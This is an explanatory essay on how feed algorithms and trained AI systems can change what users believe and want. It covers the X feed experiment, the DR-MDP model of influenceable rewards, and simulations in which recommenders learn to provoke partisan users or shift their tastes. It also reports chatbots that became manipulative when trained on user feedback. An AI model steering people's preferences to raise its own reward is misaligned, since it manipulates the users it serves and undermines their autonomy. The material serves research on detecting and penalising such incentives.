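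Exposure does not affect everyone equally either. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% among everyone else. Yet the shift in opinions came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Zhuravskaya explained to T-invariant that "you can mostly persuade those who are in doubt." The sample was too small to test this difference between groups reliably, but it fits the evidence that prompted acts mostly influence people who were already fairly receptive.

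Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the effects seem to work through engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. That describes the algorithm fairly, since it only selects posts. But the activists who write the posts are presumably trying to persuade people, and some readers' opinions did change. A system optimized only for engagement could still shift opinions if the most engaging posts were also persuasive. Zhuravskaya says the experiment cannot distinguish this possibility from a deliberate choice by X's owner, Elon Musk.

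### Why switching off the algorithm on Facebook changed nothing

Before this experiment, the best evidence on feeds came from the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they also saw less incivility and more content from moderate friends. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

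Gauthier and colleagues offer another interpretation. By 2020, a typical Facebook user might have spent ten years joining groups and following pages that the algorithm had shown them. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's ranking but still draws on those groups and pages. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off therefore compares people who have all used it, as do the last two columns of the table, which also hardly differ. Measuring the algorithm's whole effect requires people who have not yet used it.

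The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. The Meta researchers looked mainly at polarisation and political knowledge, and switching on X's algorithm did not increase affective polarisation either. It changed users' views on particular issues, mostly in one direction. If an algorithm moves everyone slightly to the right, the distance between the two sides can stay the same.

Persistence could explain why the two results differ, but Facebook's algorithm may simply never have had much political influence. It was a different company's system, running three years earlier on a platform people used for family photographs as well as politics. To test which explanation is right, researchers could open accounts for people who had never used the platform and randomly assign some of them to get the algorithm.

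In some experiments, people stopped using Facebook, and so lost both the algorithm and the posts from accounts they followed. One experiment in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, although the result fell short of the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues find some support in these results for the idea that followed accounts sustain people's opinions. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' arguments, the adverts and a good deal of news, so losing the followed accounts is only one of several possible causes.

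Another of the Meta experiments is harder to reconcile with this explanation. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, researchers gave some of 23,000 Facebook users a feed with no reshared posts for three months. The users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, yet their attitudes did not change. If opinions depended on a steady supply of posts, seeing fewer should have weakened them. Perhaps the remaining posts were enough, or perhaps an opinion formed over years no longer needs support. Newer opinions seem to be less stable. In the choice blindness experiments at Lund, a good part of the shift had faded after a week in which nothing renewed it. Following an account would keep renewing an opinion, which may matter more for opinions only a few weeks old.

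### How well the experiment supports persistence

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release for the study, goes further than the evidence when it describes the effects as "shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". The researchers inferred persistence from the lack of change in long-standing users who switched the algorithm off, and from what new users' chronological feeds would have contained. A third phase, in which the new users went back to the chronological feed for another seven weeks, would have tested persistence directly. As Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid told Science Media Centre Spain, nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades over the longer term.

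The asymmetry may also come from differences between the two groups. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated, more of them were white, and they used X more often and more for serious news. The effects hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these. But the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a dislike of having someone else decide what one reads. People with that trait may react more strongly to the algorithm than people who never thought about the setting, but they could just as plausibly resist it.

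Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same point about unmeasured traits, though she called the study rigorous. The problem affects the claim that switching the algorithm off failed to undo an earlier change. It doesn't affect the finding that switching the algorithm on changed opinions, because the researchers randomly assigned feeds among people who had all chosen the chronological one.

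The evidence about following comes from far fewer people than the headline sample. Of the 2,387 people who shared their accounts, only 556 had started on the chronological feed, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the proportion following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. For later feeds, the 9-point increase comes from only about 145 people, if roughly a quarter of the 599 who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

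People who shared their account names or installed an extension may also have differed from those who refused. The researchers assigned feeds at random but not follows, so some people may have followed a conservative activist because their opinions had already shifted. Even then, the follow could help the shift last.

To test whether the act of following changes opinions, an experiment could randomly ask some users to follow an activist and then hide the activist's posts from half of them. Another group would see the same posts without following anyone. If only the groups that saw the posts changed their opinions, and by the same amount, following would matter only because of the posts it brings. If people who followed but never saw the posts also changed their opinions, that would be evidence that the act itself has an effect. It would be cheaper to measure only how following changes the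 feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI-run accounts that browse both of X's feeds. Such accounts could follow activists at random and record how the feeds change, but they couldn't show how those feeds would affect a human reader.

### Later experiments on a platform that keeps changing

X has changed since the experiment ran in summer 2023. Timothy Graham, who studies social media at the Queensland University of Technology, examined engagement with prominent political accounts before the 2024 election. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and right-leaning accounts in general became more visible than progressive ones. If the algorithm changed then, a repeat of the experiment might find a larger effect, or an effect on different people.

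A later study of X measured values rather than opinions. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the algorithm favours posts that contradict users' stated values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike. According to *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, 715 American users took part, and the questions about values came from Schwartz's theory. The study did not test whether users' values changed.

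It does show that a small act can bring a person material that doesn't suit them. Someone who follows an activist gets posts they probably wanted, but someone who angrily corrects a stranger may get more posts like the stranger's, because the system counts the reply as engagement. This probably wouldn't draw many people towards the views they were arguing against. It might instead harden their existing views, since each reply has them defending those views in public. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, says the company has since cut recommendations of such infuriating posts by an order of magnitude.

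In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, without asking users to follow anyone or do anything else. The 9,386 participants saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between the parties. On average, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of how much more people like their own party than the other. Stray and colleagues compare this with an earlier ten-day experiment on X, in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down the feed and found a change of about 2 points.

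These changes are small, but they bear on how permanent an algorithm's influence is. T-invariant describes the shift on X as irreversible. Yet most people in these later experiments had presumably used algorithmic feeds for years, and a different ranking could still change how they felt about the other party without changing which accounts they followed. One of the two rankings that produced a statistically significant reduction on its own added posts from credible news outlets, which X's algorithm had been cutting by more than half in 2023. Switching to a chronological feed may be a weak remedy because people still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to, and nothing replaces those accounts' posts.

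All these experiments compare individuals who share one platform, so they miss any influence that reaches everybody. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that users also learn from the ranking which posts will spread, which gradually changes what anyone can read. An activist who gains followers through the algorithmic feed has a reason to post more of the same, and those posts also reach followers who use the chronological feed. The comparison group then moves in the same direction as the algorithmic-feed group, so the experiment underestimates the effect.

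Simulations can include some of these wider effects. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to five years of Italian Twitter data and estimated that a chronological feed would make the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlap more. Their model takes what those accounts post as given, so it leaves out the influence on supply that Clementson describes. It also assumes that users never repost an account they did not repost the month before. This excludes the step that mattered on X, where a user sees a stranger's posts and decides to keep seeing them.

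## A formal model of a system that can change what its user wants

A simulation that holds its users' habits fixed can't show whether a recommender would gain by changing those habits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues proposed a model that allows for such changes, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The model contains no data about people, so researchers who use it assume a rule for how a person changes, then work out which behaviour would earn a system the highest score. The answer depends a good deal on whether the score is based on what the person wanted before the change or after it.

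### The parts of the model

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and a transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R scores the step. For a film service, the state might be what the user has watched, the action might be the next recommendation, and the reward might be 1 if the user watches that film to the end. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

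A DR-MDP adds a set Θ of conditions that the person can be in. Each condition θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), the score the person would give in that condition when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The transition function gives the next state and the next condition together, so a recommendation can change both what the user has watched and how they judge the next film.

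For a practical reason, Carroll and colleagues count anything that affects a person's judgements as part of θ, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Their working definition of a person's reward function is whatever the best available method would infer from that person's feedback at the time, and existing methods can't reliably tell a taste from a mood or a mistake. Someone who turns down a second breakfast has probably not changed their preferences, but a system that learns from the refusal may record a change anyway. So a result about θ may not be a result about values. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers and criticise the model for leaving these out. Their own sketch also separates beliefs from preferences, so it could distinguish a user who has learned something from one who has come to want something else.

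Treating θ as one more part of the state works mathematically and doesn't require a new model, but someone still has to decide which condition's scores count at each step. The obvious choice is the condition the person is in at the time, but it is one of the more troublesome options.

People change even without software, so the model also needs a baseline for measuring influence. It uses a do-nothing policy, which takes an empty action at every step while the person's condition changes as it would have anyway. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of conditions more or less likely than the do-nothing policy does. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that is best for that objective influences the person. If even one of the best policies does not, there is no incentive in this sense.

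Doing nothing is hard to define for a real feed. Carroll and colleagues mention studies that compared an algorithm with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. A chronological feed is a poor baseline for long-time users of X because it already reflects the algorithm's influence.

### Bob before and after

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he remains a sceptic or goes back to being one. Bob scores the system's actions very differently as a conspiracy theorist than as a sceptic.

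| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The sceptic wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer always wants to see it, even if he lapses. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

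Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time. He scores the first exposure −100 and each later one +100. Over two steps the exposures total 0, while doing nothing would earn 20. Over three steps they earn 100 against 30, and over ten steps 800 against 100. For any horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Replacing −100 with a more negative score could lead to endless escalation. A defender of this scoring could say that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first exposure at −1,000, and lower still when more steps lie ahead. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's.

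Adding the scores up also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other. Another of the paper's examples shows how this can give odd results. Before a change, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so in both conditions they would rather the system left them alone. Over three steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system would therefore do best by influencing the person, even though they would prefer it didn't both before and after the change.

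If the scores measure happiness, it is fairly plausible that the changed person is happier and that the system has done them a favour. This is much less plausible if the scores measure clicks, because someone who has become a heavy user clicks more on everything, including things they would rather not have seen.

The scores also don't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she hates the nudge, but when she is energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her on tired days too. Many people would side with Bob the sceptic and with the energised Diana, but a rule that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently. Adding their meta-preferences, such as what Bob thinks about being changed, might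 separate the cases. A DR-MDP includes these only indirectly, so Bob's −100 could mean that he dislikes the videos or that he dislikes what they would turn him into.

### When a prompted act would pay

Bob only watches, so exposure alone changes him. In another of the paper's examples, the person's own actions cause the change. A human and a robot make onion soup together in the video game Overcooked, where each finished dish is worth 25 points. The human also prefers some jobs to others, and θ represents that preference. When θ = 0, the human gets an extra point for each soup they deliver and nothing for putting onions in the pot. When θ = 1, the reverse is true. Doing a job makes the human like it more. Each onion they put in the pot moves θ halfway to 1, and each delivery moves it halfway to 0.

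A soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a person who loves onions can collect two more points per dish than one who loves deliveries. A robot that maximises the human's reward therefore has a reason to block the plates. The human still wants a good score, so they eventually give up on deliveries and start on the onions. After three onions, θ has gone from 0 to 7/8. By leaving the human only one thing to do, the robot has changed what they enjoy without arguing for onions.

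Carroll and colleagues assumed this rule about enjoyment and did not measure it. It is far stronger than the effects in the free-choice experiments.

A much weaker effect could still be worth causing if it lasted. The paper has no example of this kind, so the following numbers are invented. An app can interrupt its user to suggest a small act, such as following an account, and the annoyance costs 1 unit of reward. With probability 0.1 the user changes, and each later step is then worth 0.5 more than before. There are H − 1 later steps, so the expected gain is

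0.1 × 0.5 × (H − 1).

This exceeds the loss of 1 when H − 1 is greater than 20, so prompting produces a net gain when the horizon is at least 22 steps. If each step is a day, the app has to count about three weeks of the user's activity.

Nine out of ten prompts fail, but the app can try again. Another prompt is worthwhile as long as at least 22 steps remain, counting the current one. With a horizon of 50 steps, the app has 29 worthwhile attempts, and if each has the same independent chance of success, about 95% of users will have changed by the end. The result is sensitive to that chance. If it were 0.01, which may be more realistic for a single tap, prompting would be worthwhile only with a horizon of at least 202 steps, and the change would also have to last that long.

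The app can learn to make this trade without a theory of psychology or a record of the user's opinions, and its designers need not have heard of self-perception. It only needs a training signal that includes the gain. If people who follow an account after a prompt visit more often in the following weeks, and training credits the prompt with those visits, the app will learn to prompt more. They might visit more because they see themselves differently or because their feed now has better posts. The signal is the same in both cases, so training on it does not favour one cause over the other.

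### Which version of the person the system serves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of which they designed to limit influence. Three of the others roughly match methods that developers use. These three objectives differ in which version of the person scores each step.

Under the real-time objective, the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This objective sums R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all steps, where θₜ is the person's condition at step t. Recommenders trained on engagement by reinforcement learning come close to this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The system therefore gains whenever it can change the user into someone who will click more later.

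The final objective replaces θₜ with θ_H, the person's condition at the end. This has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But Bob's first exposure carries no penalty, because it isn't scored by the values he held as a sceptic. Even over a single step, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10.

In a milder case, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later asks for junk food. If its training rewards her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and really is satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

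Chatbot training resembles this objective when people read a whole answer and then rate it. If the answer flatters them or sounds more confident than it should, it has already affected them by the time they rate it. Carroll and colleagues admit that the comparison is inexact. It treats each word as a step and assumes that raters return to the same condition before they read the next answer. Raters are also often not the chatbot's eventual users, so the incentive is to influence raters, and it extends to users only if the same tricks work on them.

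The initial objective uses θ₀, the person's condition at the start, for every step. Developers approximate this objective when they learn a reward model once, from what people say they want, and then train a system to maximise the modelled reward over long conversations. The objective might seem safe because the person's later judgements never count, so a system gains nothing from changing them.

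This objective can stop people from changing when they should. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward model from Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself. They call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to win him back if he recovers. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for more of the same. In the kitchen example, a robot with this objective would do the opposite of the one that blocked the plates. If the human started out caring only about deliveries, the robot would stop them from ever touching an onion, in case they came to enjoy working with onions.

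Lock-in can also happen without manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system closely aligned with people's historical preferences will become misaligned as culture and circumstances change. An assistant that learned its user's politics from ten years of messages and now suggests sentences to match might lock in those views.

Ignoring what the later person wants doesn't stop a system from influencing the user either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it and score each further step at −10. A system that serves the initial Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It turns him into someone who objects to everything it does for him, and there is no limit to how unhappy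 he could be.

Carroll and colleagues adapted the example of Derek from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and says that most people would find it hard to believe that it does.

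Parfit treats values differently, using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but foresees that in twenty years he will value wealth and security instead. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the young man to give those future values equal weight while he considers them worthless. If he expected to grow wiser, he should defer to them, but then he would in effect have already changed his mind. If he expected age to corrupt him, he should trust what he believes now.

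A DR-MDP can't represent this distinction, because it treats both a lapsed wish and a rejected value as changes in θ. Parfit was also writing about people deciding for themselves, and his argument favours what a person values *at the time of acting*, which changes over time. A system could imitate this by replanning at each step according to Derek's current values. It would still push him into poetry while he was ambitious, but it would stop once he was miserable.

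### Long horizons and short ones

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the real-time objective. It concerns a person with two possible conditions, who starts in the first. A particular action always moves them to the second, and nothing can ever move them back. Let r₀ be the highest average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run without changing the person, and let r₁ be an average that it can earn once it has changed them. If

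r₁ − r₀ > ε

for some positive number ε, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise real-time reward change the person.

In the proof, the system loses a fixed amount, C, once to bring about the change, and then gains more than ε per step on average. Over H steps, its advantage is therefore at least roughly εH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/ε. If the invented app's prompt always worked, using it would produce a net gain over horizons of four steps or more.

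Neither Bob nor the app's user meets the theorem's conditions, because Bob recovers as soon as the system stops, and the app's prompt usually fails. The same arithmetic worked for both, so the conclusion seems to hold in some cases the theorem doesn't cover. But the theorem assumes that changed people are worth more to the system in the long run, which would need evidence for a real product. It could also require a very long horizon, about 100,000 steps if C is 1,000 and ε is 0.01.

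Even if developers keep horizons short, a system can still change people by accident. A myopic system, which counts only the next step, would never give up 1 unit now for a gain next month. But suppose it can recommend either solid news or clickbait. The clickbait scores higher on the first click but leaves the user disillusioned and less keen on whatever comes next. The system serves it anyway because its score doesn't include the later loss. This influence is optimal only for short horizons, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer ones.

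Even a longer horizon has to end. If a system plans exactly two steps, its best plan is to show news first and clickbait last, because the disillusionment comes after the horizon ends. The table shows the best policies in three of the examples. Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one.

| Whose scores the system adds up | Bob, starting as a sceptic | Derek, the reluctant poet | Clickbait, over two steps |
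|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each step (real-time) | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait |
| The person at the end (final) | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | News |
| The person at the start (initial) | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| The present person, for one step only (myopic) | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait while the user still trusts it |

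The final objective does worst in Bob's case, but it is the only one that avoids clickbait altogether, because it scores everything by the disillusioned user's preferences. The initial objective protects Bob but fails in the other two cases.

Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence the user and then remove it. In one of the paper's examples, influencing a person yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a craze wearing off. Doing nothing yields 1 per step. Influence is best only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create the incentive, and extending it to 20 would remove it. A real service would also have several ways to influence users, each optimal over its own range of horizons. A horizon long enough to make clickbait unrewarding for the system might be just long enough for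 it to learn to instill habits that keep people coming back against their wishes.

It isn't always clear how far ahead a system optimizes, either. In 2016 YouTube chose each video according to how much it predicted the user would watch during the rest of the session. Such a system picks one video at a time and doesn't plan. But if engineers keep retraining the predictor on data collected under its own latest choices, each round improves the policy a little. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions, this process arrives at the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. The system then effectively optimizes over the longest period in the metric. A team that measures whether users are still subscribed after a year may therefore have built a system that optimizes a year ahead.

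### From the best policy to the one a system learns

All of these results concern the policy that would score highest, which training may never find. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) instead informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training.

Neither definition requires intent, and a DR-MDP can contain an influence incentive even if the system gains nothing from the change. Suppose developers reward a recommender only for being unpredictable. Its best policy is to recommend at random. If random recommendations happen to change people's tastes, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the system would have scored just as well had nobody changed. Some researchers would call this a side effect, but Carroll and colleagues count it as an influence incentive because the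 person has still changed.

In other cases an incentive exists, but the system can't learn it from its training. If training episodes stop after ten steps, training doesn't include the gain that makes prompting worthwhile at 22 steps. Developers often train recommenders on simulated users instead of live ones, and if the simulated users have fixed tastes, there is no gain to discover. A system trained on records of past behaviour might instead learn to prompt because the users in those records were already keen, even if prompting changes nobody.

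Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system can tell which condition a person is in, that people in the same condition change in the same way, and that training covers every condition. In 2024, most recommenders in use were still myopic, at least in form, and it was an open question whether those trained by reinforcement learning had discovered harmful long-term strategies. There is some experimental evidence for chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models became manipulative.

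Even with the right signal, a small gain can be hard to detect. In the invented example, one prompt at the start produces an average net gain of 1.45 units over a horizon of 50 steps, but only 0.05 over 22 steps. Suppose that total reward varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 10. A simple randomised test would then need about 750 users in each group to detect the larger gain four times out of five, and about 630,000 to detect the smaller one. A company with 5,000 customers could therefore train an app that learned to prompt at the longer horizon, but at the shorter one it would probably never discover that prompting increased reward. A platform with a hundred million users could discover this at either horizon.

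## What training has produced: simulated recommenders and chatbots rewarded by their users

Since 2020, several research teams have trained systems in settings where influencing users raises reward, to find out whether the systems learn to do it. They usually do, but the teams have found different kinds of influence, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for thumbs-up ratings, and a user is wondering whether to leave a dull job. The chatbot could learn to please users by agreeing with whatever they already lean towards. It could learn to steer behaviour by talking hesitant users into resigning, because people who have just resigned are in high spirits and rate the rest of the conversation generously. Or it could learn to change preferences by making cautious people value risk, because they would then rate bold advice highly for years. A user who resigned on the chatbot's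 advice might also come to value risk, but only if the act changes people in the way psychologists have proposed.

### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system learns in training to change its users. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner would not act on it however long it trained, and reports that changing the learning algorithm can reveal such an incentive even if the scoring stays the same.

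Their simplest test with rewards is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next move, so an agent that considers only its current reward should always defect. The researchers wanted the agent to defect, because an agent that cooperates has started to give up reward now to improve its future circumstances. A recommender that did the same might start to change its users.

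With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of an agent learn side by side and the program periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but with large populations and frequent copying, the agents often cooperated. An agent that cooperated on the previous move gets a higher reward on this one, so the program is more likely to copy it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. This is weaker evidence because it happened only from an artificial starting point.

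This makes short horizons a less dependable safeguard than they seem. A company that runs several versions of a feed and keeps whichever has the best figures after a month is selecting in much the same way, even if each version only predicts the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. When a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Each visit slightly raises the user's interest in the type of article at the top, and the more users like what they see there, the more often users of their type visit. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among systems with less than about 60% accuracy, however, it caused less drift, so only the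 fairly good predictors seem to have exploited the fact that users' interests could be changed.

After a few hundred steps, nearly all the visitors typically belonged to a single type. The other types had mostly stopped visiting, so this needn't mean that anyone's tastes had changed. On a real platform, an analyst who looked only at overall figures could mistake such departures for a change in users' tastes.

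Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating the systems among separate copies of the environment, so that a system that invested in its users would soon hand them over to another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the dilemma but did little to reduce the drift in the news service. They suggest that the users in different copies became less alike, so that what suited one group no longer suited the next.

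### A recommender that provokes its users

The strategy is much easier to see in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). The paper's system made 30 recommendations to one simulated user at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A "strong left" user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Showing partisan users a post from the other side made them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

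The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts to left-wing users, who seldom clicked them. It then returned to left-wing posts, which these users now clicked more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it repeated the strategy with partisan users who weren't in its training. Centrists, whom the rule didn't affect, mostly got centrist posts.

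The provocation increases total clicks if enough recommendations remain. Suppose that each opposing post multiplies a user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by 1.1 (an invented figure). Showing a strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one then loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 of a click on average, but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44. The system gets more clicks overall if it then shows at least eight left-wing posts. Seven provocations would take the user to the ceiling, so an eighth would have no benefit.

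For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans tried a crude system that recommended ten posts at random and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It got about as many clicks as the trained system. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But it also means that learning to provoke people gained the system very few extra clicks. The crude system would also polarise users by accident, since about three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side.

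The weakest part of the simulation is its assumption about how users' opinions change. In the 2023 experiment on X, the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, and their opinions hardly changed. If real users respond that way, a system that provoked them would lose clicks in the second quarter and never regain them.

### Penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked what a company could do about such a system before releasing it. They presented an earlier version in 2021, three years before the DR-MDP.

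Their simulation represents each user's tastes and each item as a direction, and users enjoy an item more the closer its direction is to their own. The users all start near 130°. They choose more predictably when their tastes are close to 80°, and even more predictably near 270°, so a recommender can earn more from users with those tastes. At each step, users expect future pages to resemble the most common items on the current one, and their tastes shift towards what those pages would satisfy. For example, someone who expects to see only crime dramas would find it convenient to like them. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

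When a recommender chose at random, users drifted towards 80°. A recommender that used long-horizon reinforcement learning pushed them the other way and gathered them around 270°, more than a third of the way round the circle from where they started. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

The researchers then changed what the long-horizon system learned to maximise. If xₜ is the item a user picks at step t, and uₜ is their taste at that moment, the ordinary score is the sum of xₜ·uₜ, which is largest when the two directions match. The new score was the sum of

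xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·uₜʳ,

where u₀ is the taste the user started with and uₜʳ is the taste they would have had by then with random recommendations. If the system turns someone into a lover of crime dramas, it still gains from the first term, but it loses on the other two if the person would otherwise have disliked them. The researchers describe this as penalising the distance between the changes a system causes and changes they consider safe.

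| Whose tastes score the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user's after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the highest score from the people it had changed, but their earlier selves would have been indifferent to what it showed them. The penalty largely solved this problem. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that leaves the system below even the plain myopic one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The 7.49 is inflated, however, because it comes from people whose tastes the system had changed in ways that raised its score.

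A real company can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen. The model ranked the two long-horizon systems correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's score. That system's actual score was −1.09, based on the tastes users would have had with random recommendations, but the model estimated 2.05. An audit of this kind might therefore reveal a problem but understate how bad it was. The model had also learned from histories in which recommenders chose largely at random, and few companies would have many records like that.

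The penalty applies to welcome changes as well as harmful ones. A recommender that introduces a delighted listener to jazz is penalized in the same way as one that draws someone into conspiracy theories. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution, since it is easier to list a few changes that are probably safe than to define a bad one.

### Simulated users who change by looking

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which users change. The experiments test whether trained systems learn to exploit such a rule, and their results agree fairly well. The drift in simulated users' tastes is therefore not evidence about whether real people's tastes would drift.

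| Simulation | What changes the user | Does it matter whether the user clicks? |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues' news service | The type of article at the top of the page | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans's political posts | A post from the opposing side | No |
| Carroll and colleagues' compass of tastes | The mix of items on the page | No |

None of these rules models how users' own actions change them. A simulated user who ignores a post changes exactly as much as one who clicks on it. The simulations therefore cover only the effects of exposure, and they are not evidence that systems learn to change people by prompting small actions.

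These simulations could easily include a rule by which users' own actions change their values. In Krueger's news service, the user's interest could rise in the article they clicked instead of the one at the top. In the political simulation, each click on a left-wing post could make the user a little more left-wing, as self-perception theory would suggest. The recommender would then not need a phase of provocation, because the posts that a left-wing user was most likely to click would also be the ones that made them click more later. A recommender that optimized only for the next click would do just as well as one that also optimized for later ones.

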